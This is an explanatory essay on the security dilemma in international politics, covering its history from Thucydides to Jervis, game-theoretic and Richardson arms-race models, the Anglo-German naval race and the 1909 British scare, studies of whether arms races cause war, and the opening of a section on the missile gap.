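# Fear of defeat and the security dilemma in cyber and AI arms races

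## How fear of defeat becomes an arms race

In a security dilemma, the measures one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, and they respond in kind. This can produce an arms race between two states even when neither wants to attack. Political scientists have used the idea to explain the Anglo-German naval rivalry before 1914 and the US-Soviet nuclear build-up, and they now apply it to cyber operations and military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

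The security dilemma arises from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority stands above states to enforce a promise or rescue a victim. A state that disarms after misjudging its neighbour therefore has nobody to appeal to. How states behave under anarchy depends partly on what they want. A security-seeking state arms to keep what it has and would stop if it felt safe, while a greedy state would arm even if it felt safe, because it wants to take from others. Both buy guns and ships, so other states can find it very hard to tell which type they are facing.

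### From Thucydides to Herz

The *History of the Peloponnesian War*, by the Athenian general and historian Thucydides, is one of the oldest accounts of a war that grew out of fear. Each side had complaints when the thirty years' truce between Athens and Sparta broke down, but Thucydides thought the growth of Athenian power, and the alarm it caused in Sparta, had made the war inevitable. He writes that the Spartans voted to fight less because of their allies' speeches than because they saw most of Greece already subject to Athens. Athens was in fact expanding, though, so fear is only part of his explanation. He also reports that Sparta, slow to go to war and busy with wars at home, did little for years while Athens grew, and decided to act once the Athenians encroached on its own alliance.

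Two thousand years later the English philosopher Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live without a ruler fight for gain, for reputation, or out of "diffidence", by which he meant distrust. If a neighbour may come with his friends to take your house and your life, he reasoned, the most sensible protection is "anticipation", which means mastering him, and anyone else you can, before they grow dangerous. Later theorists have relied heavily on his next argument, that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, and that even a few of them are enough to force everyone else to expand too. Those who would happily stay "within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by only defending themselves. Hobbes thought that kings lived permanently in this posture, with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, although he conceded that their subjects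 could still work and prosper.

The modern term dates from the early nuclear age. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist John Herz (1950) described groups that live side by side without any higher unity and therefore worry about being "attacked, subjected, dominated, or annihilated". To escape the power of the others, each group gathers more power. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats.

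The historian Herbert Butterfield (1950) came to a similar idea at the same time in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*. He argued that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, whereas historians long afterwards often find that each side was half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. In a 1951 book, he argued that this predicament was psychological, because leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful but cannot enter into the fear they cause in others. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) contrasts Herz's view that fear created a structure of conflict between groups with Butterfield's view that the fear itself came from an inescapable failure of understanding. Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome what he called "Hobbesian fear", as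 Wheeler (2008) recounts in *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*. Herz thought that leaders who understood the dilemma could soften it.

### The arming game

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) brought these ideas closer to a theory by specifying when the dilemma is severe or mild. He started from a parable by Rousseau in which several hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. Every hunter would prefer to cooperate, but he will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay.

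A security-seeking state deciding whether to arm ranks the possible outcomes in the same order. With illustrative numbers, it gets 4 points if both sides hold back, 3 if only it arms, 2 if both arm, and 0 if only the rival arms.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 4p on average, because the state gets 4 if the rival also restrains itself and nothing otherwise. Arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. A state that likes mutual restraint best will still arm if it puts the chance of the rival's restraint at 60%.

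Now suppose that a state caught unarmed loses its independence, and score that outcome at −8. Restraint is then worth 4p − 8(1 − p), or 12p − 8, and it beats arming only when p is greater than 10/11, about 91%. The state is no greedier and its rival no more hostile than before, but a level of trust that used to be enough is now too low. If two states each saw an 80% chance that the other would show restraint, both would have held back in the first game, but now both arm, and each sees the other doing what it had feared.

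Jervis reached the same result without the arithmetic. He argued that the fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else, and that a state that is exploited can ultimately lose its sovereignty. States that a surprise attack cannot destroy have time to wait and see. If being caught unarmed were worth 1 point, because the state could mobilise late and survive, the threshold in the game would fall to one half. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could ignore small upheavals on the Continent and stop an aggressor after he had shown himself. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not safely wait that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb also depended on how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash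 programme thought that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

The other payoffs matter too. If an arms race is so expensive or so likely to end in war that mutual arming is worth 1 point instead of 2, restraint is the better choice in the original game once p passes one half. Lowering the value of arming against an unarmed rival from 3 to 2 has the same effect. But this calculation applies only to security-seeking states. A greedy state might score arming against an unarmed rival at 5, above the 4 for mutual restraint. It does better by arming whether or not the rival does, so trust will not restrain it. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two such states come to dread mutual arming more than being caught unarmed, the game becomes Chicken, and each side has a reason to look reckless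 so that the other will back down.

Officials have reasoned this way without game theory. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson argued that if Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off, but this was still preferable to letting Russia build alone. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build, but Jervis points out that he never listed the possibility that neither side would build.

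### When attack is easy and arms look alike

Jervis held that two features of the military world determine how severe the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack and take compared with holding and protecting. He split it into two practical questions: how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival puts into forces for attack, and whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

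Whether an arms race grows or dies down depends on how much a state must spend to offset its rival's increase. Where defence has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added, and the rival can reply with a still smaller increase, so the race dies down. If every reply is half the size of the increase that prompted it, a first step of 100 leads to replies of 50, 25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 200. If every reply is a fifth larger than the last step, the total grows without limit. The danger in a crisis depends on how much a state gains by striking first. Where the first blow decides the war, a state that only suspects an attack has a reason to pre-empt it, and its rival knows this. Expecting a short war also leads states to arm early and heavily, because the war may end before their factories can contribute.

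The second feature is whether observers can distinguish offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, a state seeking security can buy defensive arms without frightening other states, and a neighbour that starts to buy offensive ones gives warning. Jervis combined the two features into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Most dangerous: states can protect themselves only by threatening others, and waiting is risky | The dilemma persists, but security-seeking states can often all be safe at once |
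| Observers can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; build-ups give warning | Safest: states can defend themselves cheaply without alarming anyone |

People have long disputed whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Booth and Wheeler largely agree with the sceptics. They note that a shield is a vital part of an attack when its owner also carries a sword. Russian and Chinese planners have distrusted American missile defences for this reason, since the defences could blunt their retaliation after an American first strike. Jervis knew that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, which look thoroughly defensive. But he thought the sceptics went too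 far, because a fort or a fixed gun cannot occupy territory, and a state that relied mostly on such things would not be much of a menace. His position seems stronger than the sceptics' for fortifications, but weaker for anything mobile. It is weaker still for computer networks, where an intruder can use the same hidden access to spy or to sabotage.

States have sometimes created the safer situation by treaty. Under the Washington agreements of 1922, Japan and the United States each gave up some ability to attack in return for a better defence. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. An American fleet without fortified bases would have had trouble attacking Japan, and the smaller Japanese fleet could not expect to win far from home.

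Leaders' beliefs about the offence-defence balance can matter more than the balance itself. Before 1914 most leaders thought that attack had a large advantage, and their armies planned accordingly. The war then showed that, with trenches and machine guns, defence had the advantage. Jervis reckoned that Europe could have been in the safest of his four situations in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood the weapons they already owned. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who made the most ambitious case that the offence-defence balance causes war, also thought such illusions were a large part of the cause. He admitted that their roots were obscure and a cure hard to find.

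### Richardson's equations

The arming game describes a single choice. In 1919, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson published a pair of equations to describe the race itself. Let x and y be the armaments of two states.

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a state's armaments grow. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, which Richardson interpreted as fear. The coefficients a and b measure how much the fatigue and expense of existing forces slow further growth. The constants g and h represent grievances and are negative if a state is content.

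The two states are in balance when both rates are zero. The balance is stable if ab is greater than kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs fear. If kl is greater, any push above the balance point grows without limit. For two identical states, the balance is stable if a exceeds k, and each state's armaments settle at g/(a − k). With g = 10 and a = 0.5, each state settles at 100 units if k is 0.40 and at 200 if k is 0.45. Armaments therefore double when both sides react one-eighth more sharply, even though their grievances are unchanged. At k = 0.5, armaments never settle.

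States can race even without a grievance. Suppose both are content, with g = −10, but nervous, with k = 0.6 and a = 0.5. The balance point is again 100 units each, but it is now unstable, so the states gradually disarm if both start at 99 and race if both start at 101. Richardson saw a serious moral point in this, because an outsider watching the race cannot easily tell which coefficient drives it. He suspected that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was defensiveness, a high k rather than a high g. The equations also imply that two aggrieved states that scrap all their weapons will start to build again at once, since each state's rate of growth then equals its grievance.

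Richardson tried his model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a mathematics lecture, reports that the four countries together spent £199.2 million in 1909 and £289.0 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the level of spending, the four points fell almost on a straight line, which implied that fear exceeded fatigue by about 0.73 a year and that the race had started from a level near £195 million. Spending above that level roughly doubled each year, from about £4 million in 1909 to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million in the next four years. Richardson also tested a version in which each state reacts only to the gap between its rival's forces and its own. Because that version always settles down, he concluded that rivalry alone could not explain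 arms races, though he did not doubt that it had some effect.

A line through four points is weak evidence, and Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, finds little statistical support for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan looked like the best case, because their military spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a pattern of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. A more basic problem is that budget totals alone cannot show why spending grows exponentially on both sides. The cause may be fear of the other side, domestic arms industries and ministries that would have pressed for growth anyway, or a third country that alarms both. Dieter Senghaas, a critic whom Smith cites, thought the histories of particular weapons systems showed that the action-reaction account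 was highly dubious if not plainly false.

Richardson wrote that his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Later theorists modelled states that look ahead before they build. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, two states may arm until attacking is no longer worthwhile and then stop, leaving a standoff. Or they may fight at the outset, with hardly any arms race beforehand, because they foresee that building to that level would not be worth the cost. The peaceful build-up is more likely where technology favours defence and neither state places much value on taking territory.

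### Why the fear persists

Talks may fail to stop an arms race that both states would prefer to end, partly because each government knows its own forces better than its rival does and has reasons to keep it that way. A weak state gains by looking strong, while a strong one may hide its best weapon so that its rival cannot prepare a counter. As Booth and Wheeler observe, governments take great trouble over secrecy and sometimes deliberately deceive, so a state's general statements about its own forces carry little weight abroad, though inspection can help.

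Uncertainty about intentions is harder to resolve than uncertainty about weapons, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot see what their owner wants them for. Booth and Wheeler use a phrase from philosophy, the "other minds problem", for the inability of one state's leaders ever to know fully what another's are thinking. They think this problem never goes away entirely, even among friends. People who know each other well often misread one another, and misreading is even more common between governments that have different histories and are hiding things from one another.

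Fear also comes from the commitment problem, which is that a state cannot bind itself not to use power it will gain later. This problem would remain even if both sides knew each other's forces and intentions exactly. A rising state might sincerely offer to respect its neighbour's borders. The neighbour could believe the offer and still be afraid, because in ten years the rising state would be much stronger and might have different leaders, and no court would hold it to its promise. Jervis wrote that leaders who favour the status quo "cannot bind themselves and their successors" to the same path. The declining state may even consider a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall a blow that seems imminent. Jervis quotes Bismarck as calling preventive war suicide from fear of death, but also as saying that no government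 that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

### Reassurance or strength

A government that watches its rival arm has to interpret the build-up and then decide how to respond. Booth and Wheeler call these the dilemma of interpretation and the dilemma of response. Two models lead to opposite responses, and each is right about one kind of rival. In the spiral model, threats and build-ups provoke a frightened rival, so reassurance works better. The deterrence model favours strength, because restraint invites an ambitious rival to attack. When a state threatens a frightened neighbour, both end up less safe although both sought only safety, which Booth and Wheeler call a security paradox. Reassuring a greedy neighbour, however, gives it time to arm.

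Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, arguing that states that want only safety can have sound reasons to compete in ways that sour their relations. Misunderstanding makes the spiral worse. In an exchange from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, reprinted by Jervis, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression need fear the treaty, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, citing the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. Anyone who reasons this way will take every Soviet objection as proof of Soviet guilt. Leaders who cannot imagine that their own weapons frighten others will also think that buying more costs them only money.

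Britain's appeasement of Hitler is a famous example of the opposite mistake, treating an aggressor as an insecure defender of what he had. Many in Britain had come to see the First World War as an avoidable blunder, which inclined them to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. Jervis judges that the policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but that against the real Germany it helped to destroy Europe. By January 1939 even Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, had doubts. When Mussolini assured him that German rearmament was defensive, he replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more arms for. Asking whether a state is arming beyond its defensive needs is a sensible test, but Jervis warns that states apply it badly because they underestimate how threatening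 they look to others.

Glaser argues that a security-seeking state can sometimes show that it is one through its choice of arms. Where observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, the state can buy defensive forces, accept limits on offensive ones, or restrain itself unilaterally. A greedy state would be reluctant to do any of these because it would be giving up the means of conquest. Andrew Kydd, another American political scientist, worked out that such a gesture must be large enough that a greedy state would refuse to make it, yet safe enough that a security-seeking state would dare to. He applied this to the end of the Cold War and to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops.

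The arming game gives a rough idea of how strong a signal a gesture must be. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be security-seeking or greedy, and assume, generously, that every security-seeking rival will restrain itself. The threshold of 2/3 amounts to odds of two to one, so a gesture moves the state past it if a security-seeking rival is more than twice as likely as a greedy one to make that gesture. When being caught unarmed means subjugation, the threshold is 10/11, or odds of ten to one, and a security-seeking rival must be more than ten times as likely to make the gesture. Few disarmament offers are that strong a signal, because a greedy state that can wait can make many concessions if they lull its victim.

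John Mearsheimer, the best-known advocate of offensive realism, replies that no state can ever be sure of another's intentions, because they are hidden and can change with the next government. Since every great power can also do some harm, he argues, the prudent course is to gain as much power as possible. Barry Posen, whom Booth and Wheeler quote, likewise says that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

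Mearsheimer's premise is hard to dispute, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. In the game, restraint never required certainty. It required a probability of two in three, or ten in eleven, and a state that treats every doubt as though p were zero throws away information it has. The conclusion could still hold if defeat were terrible enough. If defeat is scored at −98, the required odds become a hundred to one, and no ordinary gesture will create that much confidence. The dispute between Mearsheimer and his critics is therefore largely about how bad it would be to be wrong, and how quickly a state could recover. Jervis suggests limiting the harm by dividing a large bargain into many small ones. Each rival can then see whether the other has kept its word before risking more, and a betrayal at any single step does little damage. This makes restraint the better choice at a level of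 trust that frightened governments may actually have.

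## The Anglo-German naval race and the British scare of 1909

Britain and Germany tried for several years before 1914 to reach a deal over their battleships, but failed. The race had begun with two German navy laws, of 1898 and 1900, which committed Germany to a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the fleet, wanted two German capital ships (battleships and the largest cruisers) for every three British ones, which he thought would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. According to the historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), Tirpitz also wanted to use the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. A state seeking only security would have had little use for such pressure, so ambition drove the German side of the race at least as much as fear did.

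Britain took some years to react. Until after 1906, its naval planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. Germany became the obvious rival once Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet and Britain had settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia.

### What each side feared

Germans feared that Britain would destroy their fleet before it was strong enough to defend itself. Britain had done something similar in 1807, when it bombarded neutral Copenhagen and carried off the Danish navy to keep it from Napoleon. Admiral John Fisher, who in 1904 became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, privately suggested to Edward VII a preventive attack of this kind on the German fleet, but the king rejected the idea.

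The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, knew of the German fear from people who had been in Germany. He called it "a most wild apprehension" in the House of Commons on 29 March 1909 (Hansard, 1909). He accepted that every British debate about naval spending would feed it but, with the blindness that Butterfield described, he plainly found it hard to see his own country as a threat.

The British feared invasion or starvation, since an enemy that controlled the North Sea could land an army or cut off food imports. Grey argued that Britain had more to fear than Germany did. However large the British navy grew, he said, it could not threaten German independence, because the British army was too small to do anything on German soil unaided. Germany already had a great army, and if it gained the stronger navy as well, Britain's "very existence" would be at stake. If so, Britain was playing the harsher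 version of the arming game, in which only near-certainty about the rival justifies restraint. But Grey's argument leaves out the threat of a blockade. British planners were preparing one, along with a campaign of economic warfare, and neither required an army.

### How the Dreadnought reset the count

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns instead of the usual four, and turbines that made it faster than earlier battleships. Navies soon called all such ships dreadnoughts, and often included the new battle cruisers, which were equally well gunned but faster and more lightly armoured. American and Japanese designers were working on similar battleships, so waiting would not have preserved Britain's old advantage for long.

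Britain had 40 first-class pre-dreadnought battleships that would still be under twenty years old in 1912, and Germany had 20. In March 1908 Britain had ten dreadnoughts built or under construction, and Germany had five. Britain led two to one in both types, but its lead was twenty ships in the older type and only five in dreadnoughts. A 1908 German navy law raised the building rate to four large ships a year for the next four years. At that rate, Germany could close the five-ship gap in little more than a year if Britain started no new ships.

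The value of the older ships therefore mattered. Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy's minister), compared them to a manufacturer's ageing machines, still useful but with a shortened life (Hansard, 16 March 1909). He added that Britain had crews and dockyards for only about fifty battleships, so an old one would have to leave the fleet for every new one that joined. Grey thought the old ships would count for a great deal while each side had about a dozen dreadnoughts, but very little once each had more than twenty. A letter in The Spectator (1909) objected that counting only dreadnoughts hid the relative strength of the two fleets. The objection seems right for 1911 and 1912, the years people had panicked about, since Britain still had twice as many older battleships as Germany.

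### The scare of 1909

The British alarm began with reports about German factories, which Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces through the Admiralty's files. In 1906 the British naval attaché in Berlin, Commander Philip Dumas, toured the German shipyards and reported that six of them could simultaneously build one battleship each in two years. The slowest job was making the heavy guns and their mountings, the machinery that carried and turned them. In Germany most of this work fell to Krupp, whose plant at Essen had been growing by about five acres a year. In August 1907 Dumas found two workshops of 22,000 square metres each going up there for government orders alone. By July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Edmond Slade, believed that Germany could soon lay down eight or nine battleships a year. Two months earlier, the Admiralty had estimated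 Britain's own maximum at six.

None of this caused a panic while Germany kept to its published timetable, but in the autumn of 1908 it seemed to be moving ahead of it. On 13 October a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships of the 1909 programme to builders, nearly six months before the contracts were due and before the German parliament had approved the money. The new attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and added in November that the builders were collecting materials.

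The Admiralty then made two cautious assumptions. It had good evidence that Germany had ordered two ships early, but assumed that Germany might be doing the same for all four ships in the 1909 programme. It also assumed that ships begun early would be finished early, in little more than two years. On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords, the admirals on the navy's governing board, signed a statement that the acceleration was real, and made it known that they would resign together if ministers ignored them.

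McKenna told the Commons on 16 March that Germany might have 13 dreadnoughts in 1911 and 17 by April 1912. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, calculated that if both countries took two years to build a ship, Germany would lead Britain by 13 to 10 in December 1910 and could lead by 17 to 14 in July 1911.

| Source of the figure | German dreadnoughts | By when |
|---|---|---|
| British calculations before the reports | 13 | Spring 1912 |
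| McKenna, March 1909 | 17 possible | April 1912 |
| Fisher and the other Sea Lords, 1909 | 21 possible | April 1912 |
| German government, March 1909 | 13 | End of 1912 |
| Actual number | 10 | Spring 1912 |

The German government told Grey that it had promised two contracts in advance but would not speed up its programme. Tirpitz told the German parliament that he had promised the contracts early to get a better price, and that one of the yards had started work early to avoid dismissing workmen. This explanation predated the scare. Dumas later said that he had given Fisher much the same explanation in August 1908, and a letter Fisher wrote ten days after their meeting mentions slack work in the German yards.

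Grey accepted the German assurance as sincere but did not think it settled the matter. He said a government could keep its word for now while stockpiling gun mountings, then build very fast if the political situation changed. Arthur Lee, who moved the opposition's motion of censure, said, "A declaration of intention may become obsolete in a week." Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". When Tirpitz admitted ordering ships ahead of schedule, which he had always denied, his other denials became harder to believe.

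The assurance turned out to be true. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, so Germany could not have accelerated as Britain feared. McKenna had expected the four ships of the 1908 programme in the autumn of 1910, but the official dates the Admiralty gave parliament a year later had them completed between June and August 1911 (Hansard, 1910). The two ships ordered early were due on 8 April 1912, three years after the normal contract date. Seligmann suggests that the Admiralty was so wrong because its informants could see new workshops and well-run yards but paid little attention to the German navy's slow inspections and late design changes, or to the armour-plate monopoly, which rarely delivered on time. Half a century later, American estimates of Soviet missile numbers were also far too high.

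David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Winston Churchill, then at the Board of Trade, resisted the Admiralty's demands in cabinet. Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, the economists had offered four, and they had compromised on eight. The government's plan of March 1909 provided for four dreadnoughts that year and asked for power to order another four if necessary. Crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", demanding all eight at once.

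In July McKenna announced that Britain would also build the second four ships. Hansard records that by then he gave other reasons besides German acceleration. Italy and Austria had each begun programmes of four dreadnoughts, and over three years Britain had laid down eight large ships to Germany's eleven. The navy's budget rose from about £35 million to £40.6 million in the Hansard figures for 1910.

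### Who supplied the reports, and what they stood to gain

Lloyd George dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip". The best-known informant was a contractor, H. H. Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made heavy guns and mountings and was short of work. In May 1906 he warned the government that Krupp was installing machinery to greatly increase its output. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, published on the campaign site Arming All Sides, holds him largely responsible for the scare and adds that Churchill later admitted Mulliner's claims were entirely false.

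The Admiralty's files don't support so large a role for Mulliner. Captain Henry Jackson, who read his first letter there, asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source", and Slade noted in 1908 that Mulliner's latest news only confirmed what the attachés had already reported. Mulliner's firm, Coventry, did gain a little. According to Hansard, the government said in April 1909 that it would give the firm a trial order for gun mountings. Mulliner thought the Admiralty had treated him badly, and he told his story to *The Times* that August.

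Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who had become a director of the arms firm Vickers, had more influence. He made trips to Germany at the Admiralty's request. In February 1909 the Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw the keel of a large battleship on a slip that a cruiser had just left. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, used in armour and guns, for the second half of the year, roughly as much as all the main British arms firms used in twelve months.

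Seligmann thinks the Admiralty trusted Dawson because of his naval background. But his employer, Vickers, stood to gain as much from a panic as Mulliner's did. Only three British firms could make mountings for first-class battleships, as McKenna told the Commons in July (Hansard, 1909), and Vickers was one of them. An agent of Erhardt, a German competitor of Krupp, also warned a British officer in Constantinople that Krupp was preparing to build a fleet in secret.

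However, the central fact did not depend on any of these people. Heath had no commercial interest in the matter, and Tirpitz himself confirmed the early contracts. The admirals probably believed the reports, although their service would also benefit if others believed them. Some historians have suspected that the admirals only exploited the reports to get a bigger budget, but one of the Sea Lords gave the figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague he had no reason to mislead. McKenna had come to the Admiralty committed to cutting spending, and he risked his career by changing sides.

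### How the race slackened

Each side could blame the other for the failure to stop. British ministers pointed out that they had tried restraint. From 1906 to 1908 Britain laid down three large ships, then three, then two, partly to encourage an arms agreement at the Hague peace conference of 1907, while Germany laid down one, five and five. Balfour concluded that Germany had used the time to build up its yards. This seems to support the deterrence model, since restraint did not slow a rival that wanted a bigger fleet. But Britain risked little by its restraint, because it remained well ahead throughout, and the German government had no reason to think Britain would accept anything less than a clear lead.

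German officials said that their programme followed Germany's own needs, and that they would build just as many ships even if Britain stopped building. Grey replied that British building had to depend on German building. If both statements were true, only Britain was reacting, and Richardson's account of two states frightening each other would apply only to Britain. The German claim was not quite accurate, because Germany had revised its plans in 1906 to match the new British type of ship.

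Grey wanted the two admiralties to exchange information about the progress of their shipbuilding, perhaps through naval attachés, so that each could say it knew what the other was doing. This might have prevented the panic of 1909, which was about a few contracts and how long ships took to build, but it would not have resolved the larger dispute. Grey admitted that any agreement would have to preserve British superiority, and that a German government that signed one would be accused at home of helping Britain get its way.

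The last serious attempt at an agreement came in February 1912, when Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin. Bönker thinks these talks never had a chance. Tirpitz could block any agreement, Britain wanted to keep its lead while spending less, and a new German navy bill that year ended any remaining hope. Shipbuilders, newspapers and navy leagues in both countries also had reasons to keep the competition going.

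By then Britain was winning the race. The Liberal government had raised taxes to pay for its ships, setting off a constitutional crisis, while Germany struggled to find new revenue and a growing number of critics there wanted to put the army first. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required.

### Do arms races cause wars?

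Grey later blamed the First World War on the growth of armaments, and the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations. The 1930s seemed to support the opposite view, as History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts, because the democracies had failed to arm as fast as Germany, Italy and Japan. Political scientists later counted cases to try to settle whether arms races cause wars.

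Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted curves to each state's military spending to see how fast it had been growing before the dispute, then combined the two sides' results into an index. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not replicate this result for the years 1816 to 1970. Wallace had never published his measure, and a steep build-up by only one side could probably have counted as an arms race under it. Using different coding and 86 disputes, Diehl found that war followed 3 of the 13 disputes that came after an arms race and 9 of the other 73.

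The two world wars account for much of the difference. Wallace treated each pair of opposing states as a separate case. In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary faced Britain, France and Russia, which makes six pairs, and all five states had been arming. A study that counts pairs therefore records six arms races that ended in war, although they had a common origin and most of the states joined because their allies or enemies had. Adding six such pairs to Diehl's table would raise the share of arms races that ended in war from 23% to 47%, although only one war had been added. Wallace even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Soviet Union entered a war that was already under way. Significance tests assume independent cases, so counting this way also makes the result look far more certain than it is.

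In 1997 Susan Sample compared the rival measures of arms races and lists of disputes. One of the tables from this debate, which Miller (2025) reprints for students, combines Diehl's measure with 257 disputes involving major states. War followed 14 of the 53 disputes with an arms race and 17 of the 204 without one. If arms races made no difference and the disputes were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in ten thousand, and a gap as large as Diehl's about three times in ten. Sample also found that the link between arms races and war held when she removed the contested pairs from the world wars.

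All three studies began with disputes, so they left out any arms race that frightened both sides enough to prevent one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed this by identifying arms races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Miller adapted their approach to 2,324 confrontations between rivals, counting those that killed at least 1,000 people as wars. This test again starts from confrontations, so it cannot detect build-ups that prevented them. Miller also describes the measure of build-ups as unfinished.

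| Study | Cases | War after an arms race | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Excluding Wallace, war followed between a fifth and a quarter of the arms races in these tables, two or three times the rate without an arms race. In Miller's data, nine in ten wars had no mutual build-up before them.

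It is harder to say whether the arms races themselves raised the risk. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if states armed because they already expected to fight. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (Rider, 2013) finds that arms races are most likely where rivals are competing over something important to them. Such disputes are dangerous even without an arms race, which gives some reason to suspect that the link is spurious. Still, none of the four tables shows fewer wars after an arms race, which counts against the old maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war.

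### The naval race and the war of 1914

The naval race is a rather poor example of an arms race that leads to war. Britain had won it by about 1912, and diplomats had learned to set the subject aside. The crisis of July 1914 began in the Balkans, and by then German leaders were most alarmed by the build-up of the Russian army, which they expected to become much stronger by 1917. Bönker agrees that the naval race did not cause the decision to go to war.

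He thinks the race mattered indirectly. Losing it added to the panic of German leaders who believed their country was about to lose its place as a world power, and he thinks they would not have taken the risks they did in July 1914 without that panic. In Britain, years of alarm about the German fleet influenced the decision to fight when Germany invaded Belgium and France. Many historians of the Royal Navy and the British Empire now consider the race less important even to British naval policy, which also had to cover the defence of a worldwide empire. Historians of German policy still regard Tirpitz's challenge as serious.

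The evidence that the naval race affected Britain seems stronger than the evidence that it affected Germany. After 1908, Britain planned its fleet, its blockade and much of its diplomacy around a German threat, so by 1914 its leaders had a clear idea of which country they might have to fight. German leaders had several reasons to feel that time was against them, and it is difficult to show that they would have felt otherwise had they not lost the naval race.

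## The missile gap, 1957 to 1962

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead between the two countries in about half an hour. This supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. Early in 1960, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

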